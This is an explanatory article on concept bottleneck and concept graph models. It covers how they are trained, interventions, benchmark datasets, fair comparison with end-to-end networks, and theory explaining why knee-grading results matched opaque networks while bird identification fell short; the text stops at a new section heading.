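# Concept bottleneck models and concept graph models: can prediction through human-readable concepts match end-to-end networks?

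## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what would count as matching an end-to-end network?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first predicts concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Most neural networks have no such middle step. They learn end to end, from raw input to final answer, and their intermediate values have no names. These opaque networks are the usual baseline for judging a concept-based model.

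*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than a hundred papers on it. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to concepts that depend on one another along a graph. Both designs are attractive because a person can inspect and correct the middle step. The standing worry is that this step reduces accuracy, and whether it does depends a good deal on what is being compared.

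### The knee x-ray example

A radiologist grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis by looking for bone spurs, narrowed joint space and hardened bone. An opaque network predicts the grade directly from the pixels. If it gives a healthy-looking knee a high grade, the radiologist can't easily tell whether an image artefact registered as a bone spur.

Write $x$ for the input (the x-ray), $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ for the annotated values of the $k$ concepts, and $y$ for the label (the grade). A concept predictor $g$ maps the input to concept predictions $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A label predictor $f$ maps those to the final prediction:

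$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The bottleneck is that $f$ receives only the $k$ numbers in $\hat{c}$, not $x$ itself. Koh and colleagues' knee model, for example, reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels to ten numbers. Task accuracy is how often (or how closely) $\hat{y}$ agrees with $y$, and concept accuracy is how often (or how closely) $\hat{c}$ agrees with $c$.

Koh and colleagues build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to $k$ units and adding a loss that trains each unit to match one annotated concept. For the knee task, $g$ is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network pretrained on everyday photographs, and $f$ is a small three-layer network. For the bird task, $g$ is Inception-v3, another image network, and $f$ is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of concept scores. The large image network inside $g$ is called the backbone.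 Annotators have to supply concepts only for the training data; after training, the model needs just the image.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example is a triple $(x^{(i)}, c^{(i)}, y^{(i)})$. Let $L_Y$ measure the error on the label and $L_C$ the total error over all $k$ concepts.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, each to the true annotations:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big).$$

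The label predictor here learns from perfect concepts, and then at test time has to work with imperfect ones. Sequential training fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way but fits $f$ to what $\hat{g}$ actually produces:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Now $f$ can allow for regular mistakes. If $\hat{g}$ is bad at detecting hardened bone, $f$ can give that concept little weight. Joint training fits everything at once:

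$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x^{(i)}), c^{(i)}\big) \Big], \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a label error. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the concept term disappears and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with one narrow layer whose units have no assigned meaning. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the label stops influencing $g$, so $g$ fits only the concepts, $f$ learns to predict the label from $g$'s outputs, and joint training becomes sequential training. At intermediate values, label errors also affect $g$ and can make its predicted concepts deviate from their annotations where that improves label prediction.

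A joint bottleneck is therefore a family of models, one for each value of $\lambda$, and a reported accuracy applies to only one of them. Koh and colleagues tried several values and kept the model with the best task accuracy among those whose concept accuracy stayed high, which gave $\lambda = 1$ for knees and $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds. The two tasks use different loss functions, so the hundredfold difference isn't very meaningful. No training scheme has become standard since. Knab and colleagues find that joint and sequential training are both widely used, and note that independent training needs concept labels for both halves of the model, which many datasets lack.

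### Hard concepts, soft concepts and interventions

Radiologists grade a bone spur on a scale, but "has a red wing" is a yes-or-no matter, and for concepts like that the form of the message from $g$ to $f$ makes a difference. For each yes-or-no concept the network computes an unbounded score, the logit $\ell_j$, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability:

$$P(\hat{c}_j = 1) = \sigma(\ell_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell_j}}.$$

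A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88, and a logit of 4 to about 0.98. A model can pass $f$ the logit, the probability (a soft concept), or the probability rounded to 0 or 1 (a hard concept). A hard concept carries at most one bit. A soft concept or a logit can also carry information about how clear the evidence was, or about the species in ways that have nothing to do with wings. Researchers call this unrelated information leakage. Most published models still use continuous values, according to Knab and colleagues. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, the independent scheme trains $f$ on hard annotations, while the sequential and joint schemes pass it logits.

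An intervention replaces a predicted concept with another value, usually the true one, and recomputes the prediction. Suppose a label predictor for knees is $f(\hat{c}) = 0.3 + 0.6 \times \text{spur} + 0.5 \times \text{narrowing}$. If $g$ outputs a spur score of 2 and a narrowing score of 1, the predicted grade is 2.0. If a radiologist sees that the apparent spur is an artefact and sets its score to 0, the grade drops to 0.8. The edit is less straightforward when the concepts are logits, because no finite logit means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues set the logit $\ell_j$ to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if absent.

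Koh and colleagues note that an intervention changes a number inside the model and implies nothing about cause and effect in the patient. For example, if arthritis causes swelling, then swelling can help predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling prediction can improve the predicted grade, even though inducing swelling in a knee would not cause arthritis.

Intervention also distinguishes concept bottleneck models from some similar models. A multitask network predicts both the concepts and the label from shared features, so editing a concept doesn't change the predicted label. Editing a concept does affect the prediction in a model with a side channel, meaning a path from $x$ to $y$ that bypasses the concepts, but the side channel may still carry information about that concept that the edit doesn't correct.

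### Why people expected concepts to cost accuracy

The design is older than its name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as gender, hair colour and eyeglasses. A final classifier compared the trait scores of two faces to decide whether they belonged to the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark with 6,000 test pairs, the method was right 83.62% of the time and cut the error rate of the best earlier method by about 24%. A model built on nameable traits was therefore the state of the art at the time. Because many visual cues to identity are hard to put into words, Kumar and colleagues also trained "simile" classifiers, which score how much a region of a face resembles the same region on a reference person. Traits and similes together reached 85.29%. The improvement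 over traits alone is only about one standard deviation across test folds, but it is consistent with the idea that a list of describable traits misses some information useful for recognising faces.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table linking the animals to 85 attributes. A system with an attribute layer could then recognise an animal it had no training images of, given only its row in the table.

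End-to-end networks soon overtook these systems, and Koh and colleagues trace the perceived trade-off between accuracy and concepts to that result. The result is rather weak evidence for such a trade-off. Kumar and colleagues' trait classifiers used hand-designed features such as edge directions and colour histograms, whereas the later networks learned their features from data. Those networks dropped both the concepts and the hand-designed features, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two was holding accuracy back.

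A stronger reason to expect a bottleneck to reduce accuracy is that if two x-rays have identical concept values but different grades, no function of the concepts can get both right. The bottleneck loses no information about the label only if $y$ is independent of $x$ given $c$, written $y \perp x \mid c$. This means that once the concept values are known, the image adds no information about the label. A concept set with this property is complete. Knab and colleagues point out that people rarely know in advance which concepts a complete set would contain. With an incomplete set, the best possible model that truly used only the named concepts would be less accurate than the best possible opaque network. But with a limited number of training images, neither model is near its best possible accuracy, and the concept labels provide extra training information, so we can't tell from this argument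 which model will do better in a given experiment.

### The datasets

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of knee osteoarthritis, enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to the NYU Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* entry. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 of its knee x-rays. The label is a four-level severity grade, and the concepts are ten that radiologists use to assign it.

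Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes marked by a single crowd worker. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes and used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same values. For example, if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) assembled CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. It has about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities, with forty attributes per image, such as "smiling" and "wearing hat". Experimenters usually pick some of the attributes as concepts and build the label from others.

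CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog and truck. It has no concept annotations, so a concept model needs another source for them.

The 2012 version of ImageNet, which most researchers use, has 1,000 categories, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. It too lacks an attribute table like CUB's, and labelling the attributes of so many images by hand would be very expensive.

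High concept accuracy on CUB is poor evidence that a model found the concepts in the picture, because the majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A model that recognised the species by any means could look up those labels and score 100% on concept accuracy without detecting a single beak or wing. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-wide labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They differ because legs are sometimes out of frame, males and females look different, and crowd workers make mistakes. OAI's labels describe the individual x-ray, so a model cannot look up the concepts from the grade in the same way.

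### What a fair comparison needs

The accuracy gap is the task accuracy of an opaque network minus that of the concept-based model. It measures the effect of the concepts only if little else differs between the two models.

For a fair comparison, the concept bottleneck model and the end-to-end network must use the same backbone. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the same kind of bottleneck scored 70.8% on CUB with an Inception backbone and 68.3% with a ResNet-18. This 2.5-percentage-point difference is about as large as the gap between the joint bottleneck and the end-to-end network in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, so using different backbones could create or hide such a gap.

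The comparison must also be fair to the opaque network. Koh and colleagues' standard model keeps the narrow layer of $k$ units, which might handicap it, so they trained another version without that layer and found similar accuracy. Some concept models have an advantage of their own because they add extra units beside the named concepts. To match the capacity of the concept models it tests, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses an opaque baseline that is a bottleneck model with 500 extra unnamed units and a concept-loss weight of zero. This baseline also has the same backbone, optimiser and training schedule as those concept models.

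Giving both models "the same data" is difficult because, even with the same images and the same split, the bottleneck learns from triples $(x, c, y)$ and the plain opaque network only from pairs $(x, y)$. On OAI the difference is ten expert readings per x-ray. On CUB it is smaller, because the species already determines the concepts and the extra information amounts to one table of 200 species by 112 attributes. The multitask network is a baseline that corrects for this difference, because it learns from the concept labels without having to route its prediction through them. In 2020 it did slightly better than the plain network on both tasks. Comparison with the plain network measures the overall performance lost by switching to a bottleneck, but only comparison with the multitask network isolates the loss caused by the bottleneck itself. Papers report the second comparison less often than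 they should.

Matching also depends on the metric. Koh and colleagues report root mean square error for knee grades, which run from 0 to 3, and the share of birds assigned to the wrong species, and these two measures can't be converted into each other. More recent work tends to state the gap in percentage points, as *AnyBottle* (2026) does for six image datasets. With any metric, a gap means little unless it exceeds the spread between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Equal scores on an easy task also mean little, since the scores of two models that get nearly everything right can't differ much. The comparison should use predictions made before any human correction. Accuracy after correction is also worth measuring, but it describes a person and a model working together.

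Finally, "generalisation" covers two different tests. The usual one uses held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Koh and colleagues split OAI by patient, so no one's knees appear in both training and test sets, but all the x-rays come from the same study. The other test introduces a distribution shift by deliberately changing the data. For their TravelingBirds dataset, Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species was paired with one type of place during training, and the pairings were shuffled for the test. A network that had learned to identify species by their backgrounds would do well on held-out images with the old pairings and badly after the shuffle.

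Success on one test does not imply success on the other. Dominici et al. report that their graph models "match the generalisation performance" of opaque ones on held-out data, which leaves open whether they would still do so when the background changes.

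## Why did the first concept bottleneck models match on one task and fall short on another?

In 2020, Koh and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models graded knee x-rays slightly better than end-to-end networks but did worse at identifying birds. They used much the same method for both tasks, so comparing the results can help explain the accuracy gap. Most of the gap seems to depend on how much of the useful information in an image the concepts capture, and how much concept labels help a network with few training images.

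### The 2020 results

For the knee task, Koh and colleagues trained the models on 21,340 x-rays of 2,456 people and tested them on 11,320 x-rays of 1,295 other people. For the bird task, they used the dataset's own split into training and test photographs. Lower numbers are better, and each ± covers two standard deviations across random seeds.

| Model | Knee grading (OAI), root mean square error | Bird identification (CUB), % wrong |
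|---|---|---|
| Standard end-to-end network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3 ± 0.3 |
| Multitask network | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2 ± 0.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9 ± 0.6 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0 ± 1.2 |

On the knee task, the joint and sequential bottlenecks had an error about 5% lower than the standard network's, a difference well outside the spread between seeds. The independent bottleneck's error varied too much between seeds to rank it. On the bird task, every bottleneck had a higher error rate than the standard network, by 2.4 percentage points for the joint model, 6.5 for the independent model and 6.8 for the sequential model. Koh and colleagues describe the bottlenecks as comparable to standard networks on both tasks. That is a fair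 description of the knee results but a generous one of the bird results, since the sequential model made nearly 40% more mistakes than the standard network there.

The joint bird model's score also depends on whether the label predictor receives the concepts as logits or probabilities. When Koh and colleagues switched from logits to probabilities, the model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid, which converts logits to probabilities, makes training harder. Each logit corresponds to exactly one probability, so the switch removes no information. The difference must come from how well training works, or from what a linear label predictor can compute from each.

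### Extra labels or the bottleneck?

The multitask network learns from the same concept labels but has no bottleneck, which helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the bottleneck. On the knee task, training with concept labels but no bottleneck lowered the error from 0.441 to 0.425, about 70% of the improvement that the joint and sequential bottlenecks achieved. The remaining 0.007 is within the spread between seeds. The knee result is therefore good evidence that concept labels help and that the bottleneck did no measurable harm, but weak evidence that the bottleneck itself helped.

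On the bird task, concept labels lowered the multitask network's error to 16.2%. The joint bottleneck's error was 3.7 percentage points higher than the multitask network's and 2.4 points higher than the standard network's. For the sequential bottleneck, the gaps were 8.1 and 6.8 points. Comparison with the standard network understates the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, because the benefit of the extra labels offsets some of that loss.

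Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on random subsets of the data. On the knee x-rays, the sequential bottleneck needed only about 25% of the training data, or roughly 5,300 x-rays, to do as well as the standard network did with all 21,340. But it still needed more labels. With ten concept readings and one grade for each x-ray, the smaller set requires about 59,000 labels, compared with 21,340 for the standard network. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether x-rays or labels are harder to get. Koh and colleagues point out that a doctor who already has to look at an x-ray can add a few readings with little extra effort, while recruiting another patient may mean an invasive or expensive procedure.

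On the bird task, the joint bottleneck and the standard network were more accurate than the other two bottlenecks at every dataset size. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard network when there were few training photographs, but less accurate on the full dataset. A theory of the gap should explain this reversal as well as the difference between the knee and bird results.

### Lost information and learning error

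Let $R(h)$ be the expected error of a predictor $h$ on new data. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error that any function of the input $x$ can reach, and $R^*_c$ the lowest that a strict bottleneck can reach. A strict bottleneck is one whose label predictor receives nothing about $x$ beyond what the named concepts mean. If $\hat{h}_b$ is the trained bottleneck and $\hat{h}_o$ the trained opaque network, then the difference between their errors is

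$$R(\hat{h}_b) - R(\hat{h}_o) = \underbrace{(R^*_c - R^*)}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{(R(\hat{h}_b) - R^*_c)}_{\text{bottleneck's learning error}} - \underbrace{(R(\hat{h}_o) - R^*)}_{\text{opaque network's learning error}}.$$

The lost information can't be negative, because a bottleneck's prediction $f(g(x))$ is a function of $x$ and so can't do better than the best function of $x$. With unlimited data and perfect training, both learning errors shrink to zero, and a strict bottleneck can at best tie with the opaque network. With limited data, the opaque network's learning error may be large. If concept labels make the bottleneck's learning error small enough, it predicts better than the opaque network despite any information it loses.

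A complete concept set, one with $y \perp x \mid c$, removes one source of lost information. A small example makes the cost of an incomplete set concrete. Suppose each input shows two fair, independent coins, $c$ and $h$, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The label is $y = c \text{ AND } h$, so it is 1 only when both coins show heads. The annotators label only $c$. When $c = 0$, the label must be 0 and a strict bottleneck gets it right. When $c = 1$, the label equals $h$, which the bottleneck can't see, so it is right half the time whatever it answers. Its best possible accuracy is

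$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 50\% = 75\%.$$

An opaque network receives both coins as input and can reach 100%. More data won't close this gap, and concept accuracy is already perfect. A model that always outputs 0 would also score 75%. Knowing $c$ reduces the uncertainty about the label from about 0.81 bits to 0.5 bits, but it never changes the best guess.

Now suppose the concept set is complete but data are scarce. Each input shows coin $c$ and 100 irrelevant coins. The label $y$ equals $c$, except that a labeller flips it at random 30% of the time, so no model can exceed 70% accuracy on average. There are ten training examples, each with an error-free label for $c$ as well as the unreliable $y$. An opaque network has to find the relevant coin using only the ten values of $y$. Coin $c$ agrees with $y$ in about seven of the ten examples, but on average five or six of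 the irrelevant coins agree in eight or more by luck. The network will probably choose one of those and score 50% on new data. A bottleneck model can find $c$ from the concept labels, because an irrelevant coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. It then has to learn only whether $y$ tends to equal $c$ or its opposite, and it will usually reach 70%. With thousands of examples, both models would reach 70%.

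Recent papers use general learning theory to describe the same trade-off. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) starts from a standard bound on a model's error on new data,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathfrak{C}(\mathcal{H})}{N}}\right),$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the error on the training data, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\mathfrak{C}(\mathcal{H})$ measures how rich a set of functions $\mathcal{H}$ the model can choose from. An extra constraint on a bottleneck shrinks that set and with it the second term, but may raise the training error. The bound improves only if the reduction outweighs the increase. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error on new data by the training error plus a term for how far training moves the weights from a distribution chosen in advance. It derives a tighter bound for bottlenecks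 with a penalty on the information that the concepts keep about the input.

Both papers compare one kind of bottleneck with another, so neither theorem shows how bottlenecks compare with opaque networks. The theorems also give upper limits on error, so a model with the tighter limit may still have the higher error.

### When a complete concept set still loses information

Even with a complete concept set, a model can lose information about the label because it has to predict the concepts from the image, usually one at a time. Suppose a bird's wings and tail can each be red or black, the concepts are "red wing" and "red tail", and the label is whether the two colours match. The set is complete because the true concepts determine the label. Now suppose that odd lighting makes it clear in every photograph whether the colours match, but not which colours they are. The correct probabilities of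 a red wing and a red tail are then both 0.5 in every photograph, so a label predictor that receives only these two numbers gets the same input every time. If half the birds match, it scores 50%, while an opaque network can score 100%.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) proves a general version of this. It compares models that predict each concept separately with models that predict concepts along a graph, where one concept can depend on another. The measure is joint risk, the average log-loss in predicting the label and all the concepts together. For separate predictions, the best possible joint risk includes an extra cost equal to the average total correlation of the concepts,

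$$TC(c \mid x) = \sum_j H(c_j \mid x) - H(c \mid x),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Total correlation is zero when the concepts are independent of one another given the image, and positive otherwise. In the example of the wing and tail it is 1 bit, since each colour is uncertain by 1 bit but the pair together is also uncertain by only 1 bit. A graph that contains the true dependencies avoids the cost.

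The theorem assumes unlimited data and holds for any network architecture, but it concerns joint risk, not task accuracy. If the label depended only on the wing, the correlation between wing and tail would not reduce task accuracy. How often correlated concepts matter for the label is an empirical question.

### Knees and birds compared

The knee concepts are close to complete because radiologists use them to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues brought them closer by merging grades 0 and 1 of the original five-level scale, leaving four levels. The concepts can't distinguish most knees of grade 0 from knees of grade 1, because readers in the Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed most of the other features only in people who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some visit, and the training dataset records those features as absent in everyone else. Since Koh and colleagues changed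 the task to suit the concepts, the knee result doesn't show that a bottleneck would have matched an opaque network on the original scale.

Koh and colleagues also dropped eight of the 18 available clinical concepts, such as cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. Including these concepts had made the grading less accurate. The models had too few positive examples to learn to detect them, and the resulting errors outweighed any information the concepts added about the label.

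Each bird species has one row of 112 attribute values, so the true attributes determine the species if no two rows are the same. But the model has to predict those attributes from a photograph, and the sequential model gets 3.4% of them wrong, or almost four per bird. Some of these may be out of frame, and the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that confuses two species will tend to get several attributes wrong together. The standard network can use any visible detail, including ones that the attribute list leaves out. The list omits every attribute that the majority vote assigned to fewer than ten species. This probably removed some of the most useful clues, because a mark that only two or three species share can be what distinguishes them from their relatives.

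Concept labels also add less information on birds than on knees. Each knee x-ray has its own ten readings, while all bird images of the same species share one set of attribute labels. These labels still show which species resemble each other, and the multitask network's improvement of 1.3 percentage points suggests that networks can use this information.

This account fits the results, but two tasks are too few to establish it. The bird models may also have been handicapped by their linear label predictor, since the knee models had a small nonlinear one. By itself, the account also doesn't explain why the joint bird model did 4.4 percentage points better than the sequential one with the same concepts. Joint training may have made the concepts easier to use, or added extra information about the species to their scores.

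### How large can the benefit of concept labels be?

Koh and colleagues worked out an answer for a simple linear case. The input $X$ is a row of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, each with variance $\sigma_X^2$. The $k$ concepts $C$ and the label $Y$ follow

$$C = XB + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = Cb + \varepsilon_2.$$

The matrix $B$ turns inputs into concepts, and the vector $b$ gives each concept's weight in the label. The noise $\varepsilon_1$ has variance $\sigma_C^2$ in each concept, and the label noise $\varepsilon_2$ has variance $\sigma_Y^2$. For simplicity, $b$ and the columns of $B$ have length one, and the columns are at right angles to each other.

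An independent bottleneck estimates $B$ by least squares from $n$ examples of inputs and concepts, and $b$ from $n$ other examples of concepts and labels. The standard model estimates the combined weights $Bb$ directly from $n$ examples of inputs and labels. A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As $n$ goes to infinity,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

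The formula follows from a rule of thumb for least squares. When the number of examples $n$ is large, the excess error is roughly the number of weights times the noise variance, divided by $n$. The standard model fits $d$ weights in the presence of both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about $d(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)/n$. In the bottleneck model, errors in estimating $B$ add about $d\sigma_C^2/n$ to the error in the label, because only concept noise affects that step. Errors in estimating $b$ add at most about $k\sigma_Y^2/n$, because that step fits only $k$ weights. The bound is the sum of these two terms divided by the standard model's excess error.

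Take 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, so that $k/d = 0.01$. Suppose the concepts are reliable and the label is noisy, with $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$. The bound is

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.01 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} = 0.10.$$

Both excess errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the bottleneck needs at most about a tenth as many examples to get equally close to the best possible predictor. If we swap the two noise levels, so that $\sigma_C^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_Y^2 = 0.1$, the bound is

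$$\frac{1 + 0.01 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.91,$$

and the guaranteed saving is only about 9%. A short list of concepts is not enough, then. The concepts also have to be easier to predict from the input than the label is.

The formula can't explain why the bird models fell short. In this setting the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so the concept set is complete by construction, and there are never more concepts than inputs, so the ratio never exceeds 1. The number of concepts doesn't explain the contrast between the tasks either. If we treat the final features of each backbone as the input, $d$ is 512 for the knee network and 2,048 for the bird network, so $k/d$ is small for both, about 0.02 for knees and 0.05 for birds.

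The knee data may not meet the favourable condition on noise. Two radiologists graded each x-ray, and a third settled certain disagreements, but a single reader recorded the spurs and hardened bone, so the concept labels may well be noisier than the grade. The analysis also covers only linear models trained independently, with separate data for each half, so it is best read as an explanation of how a bottleneck can learn faster, not as a prediction for a ResNet.

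### How many concepts should a model have?

A longer list of concepts loses less information but gives the label predictor more weights to learn. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, study this trade-off for models built on CLIP, a network that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space. In their analysis, each image is a vector of $d$ numbers, each concept is a direction in that space, and the label is an exact linear function of the image vector. The quantity $\varepsilon$ is the squared length of the part of the label's weight vector that lies outside the span of the concept directions. The concept set is complete when $\varepsilon = 0$.

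The theorem implies that a complete concept set always beats the full image vector, and that smaller complete sets do better than larger ones. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, its penalty matters more as the number of examples $n$ increases.

These conclusions are more reliable than the theorem's exact formula. Suppose there are 500 image features, a complete set of 50 orthogonal concepts, and 40 examples with normally distributed inputs. A direct calculation shows that least squares leaves an average of $1 - 40/500 = 92\%$ of the label's variation unexplained when fitted on all the features, and $1 - 40/50 = 20\%$ when fitted on the concepts. With 50 examples, the concept model recovers the label exactly. The published formula gives about 85% for the concept model at 40 examples and stays above zero at 50, so it understates the advantage of using concepts. The error seems to come from a step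 in the proof that treats the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices as the product of their pseudoinverses, which isn't valid in general.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the trade-off on CIFAR-10. They asked GPT-4 for visual concepts that distinguish the ten classes, used CLIP to score each image's similarity to each concept, and fitted a linear label predictor on 40 to 10,000 images. Over ten random seeds, sets of fewer than 100 concepts did best when training images were scarce, and sets of more than 200 did best when they were plentiful. This is as expected if learning error dominates when images are few and lost information dominates when they are many. The backbone stayed fixed, so the experiment is close to the theory's linear setting. It is weaker evidence about models like Koh and colleagues', which also adjust the backbone during training.

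Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar note that noise in one concept score also makes least squares shrink that concept's weight towards zero and distort the weights of the others. For example, if a concept has a variance of 1 and its detector adds independent noise with a variance of 1, a model that uses only this concept will give it half its true weight. This is another reason to leave out concepts that a model can't detect reliably, as Koh and colleagues did with the rare knee features.

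### Can a model learn concepts from fewer labels?

Koh and colleagues' analysis gives the bottleneck as many concept labels as the standard model has task labels. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, try to reduce that requirement. They start with causal representation learning, which covers methods for recovering the variables that underlie a set of images, often without labels for those variables. Such a method might recover a variable for wing colour, but without a name and on an unknown scale. Fokkema and colleagues then use a small number of concept labels to work out which variable corresponds to which concept and how to convert between their scales.

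Fokkema and colleagues do this with the Group Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of irrelevant variables to zero. They prove that if the conversion is linear in features chosen in advance, then with high probability the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples. If the true weights are large enough compared with this error, the method also matches each concept to the right variable. The number of labels required grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variables.

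The theorem requires a representation that has already separated the underlying variables perfectly, which is most of the task. Features of different variables must also be nearly uncorrelated, with correlations below $1/14$, or about 0.07. Knee concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space tend to worsen together, so they would probably exceed this limit. Fokkema and colleagues report good results in experiments where the separation was imperfect, so the method may work in more cases than the proof covers. But the guarantee is only about learning the right concepts and does not limit the error in the final label.

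### Bayesian theory for full and partial bottlenecks

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, found the exact large-sample error of a linear bottleneck with Bayesian learning. Instead of choosing one set of weights, Bayesian learning averages over all possible weights in proportion to how plausible the data make them. The network computes $K$ concepts $c = Bx$ from $N$ inputs, and $M$ outputs $y = Ac$ from the concepts. The error $G_n$ measures how far the predicted distribution of labels and concepts is from the true one. For large $n$,

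$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] \approx \frac{\lambda}{n}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{CBM}} = \frac{(M+N)K}{2}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is half the number of weights, the usual value when only one setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution. Concept labels make that setting unique here, provided no concept is a weighted sum of the others. An ordinary two-step linear network has many equivalent settings, because one can rescale or mix the unnamed middle units and undo the change in the next layer. This lowers the network's effective complexity, and so its $\lambda$.

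Hayashi and Sawada conclude that the bottleneck structure worsens generalisation, but they compare networks that predict different numbers of values. With 100 inputs, 10 concepts and one output, $\lambda$ is 505 for the bottleneck, which has to predict eleven values, and 50 for a standard network with ten middle units, which has to predict only one. A multitask network is a fairer comparison because it also predicts all eleven. If the ten concepts are complete and none is redundant, the formulas give $\lambda = 505$ for a multitask network with ten middle units and 510 for one with twenty. So in this linear setting, the bottleneck generalises no worse than a multitask network, which is close to what Koh and colleagues found on the knee task.

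The result assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the model can represent it exactly, so it excludes incomplete concept sets. Hayashi and Sawada suggest applying it to linear layers on top of a frozen pretrained network, which is how many recent concept models work. The theory doesn't cover sequential training or a backbone that keeps learning. Practitioners usually train a single set of weights by gradient descent, which may give a different error than Bayesian averaging does.

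In a follow-up paper, Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, analysed models in which only some of the middle units have names. If $H_1$ units are unnamed and $H_2$ are named concepts, they prove that

$$\lambda_{\text{partial}} \le \lambda_R + \frac{H_2(M+N)}{2} \le \frac{(H_1+H_2)(M+N)}{2} = \lambda_{\text{CBM}},$$

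where $\lambda_R$ is the coefficient of an ordinary linear network with $H_1$ middle units. In the example with 100 inputs and one output, leaving five of the ten concepts unnamed lowers the coefficient from 505 to at most 302.5.

Most of this reduction, which the paper's subtitle describes as partial bottlenecks outperforming full ones, comes from an easier task. The partial model has to predict five concepts and the label, while the full model has to predict ten concepts and the label. Hayashi and Sawada acknowledge this difference in the number of supervised concepts. Their theorem doesn't separate label error from concept error, and they ran no experiments, so the paper doesn't show whether unnamed units make the label more accurate. The two-coin example suggests when they would, since a single unnamed unit that learned to represent $h$ would raise the best possible accuracy from 75%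 to 100%.

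## How do concept embeddings and side channels close the gap?

When the annotated concepts leave out something the label depends on, a model can recover the lost accuracy only if more information reaches the label predictor. The two main ways to provide it are concept embeddings and side channels. A concept embedding model replaces each concept's single score with a vector, which can hold details that the concept's name doesn't cover. A model with a side channel keeps the single scores and adds a separate path from the input to the label. Both usually bring task accuracy to about the level of an end-to-end network, but part of the prediction then depends on numbers that don't correspond to any named concept.

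### Two vectors for each concept

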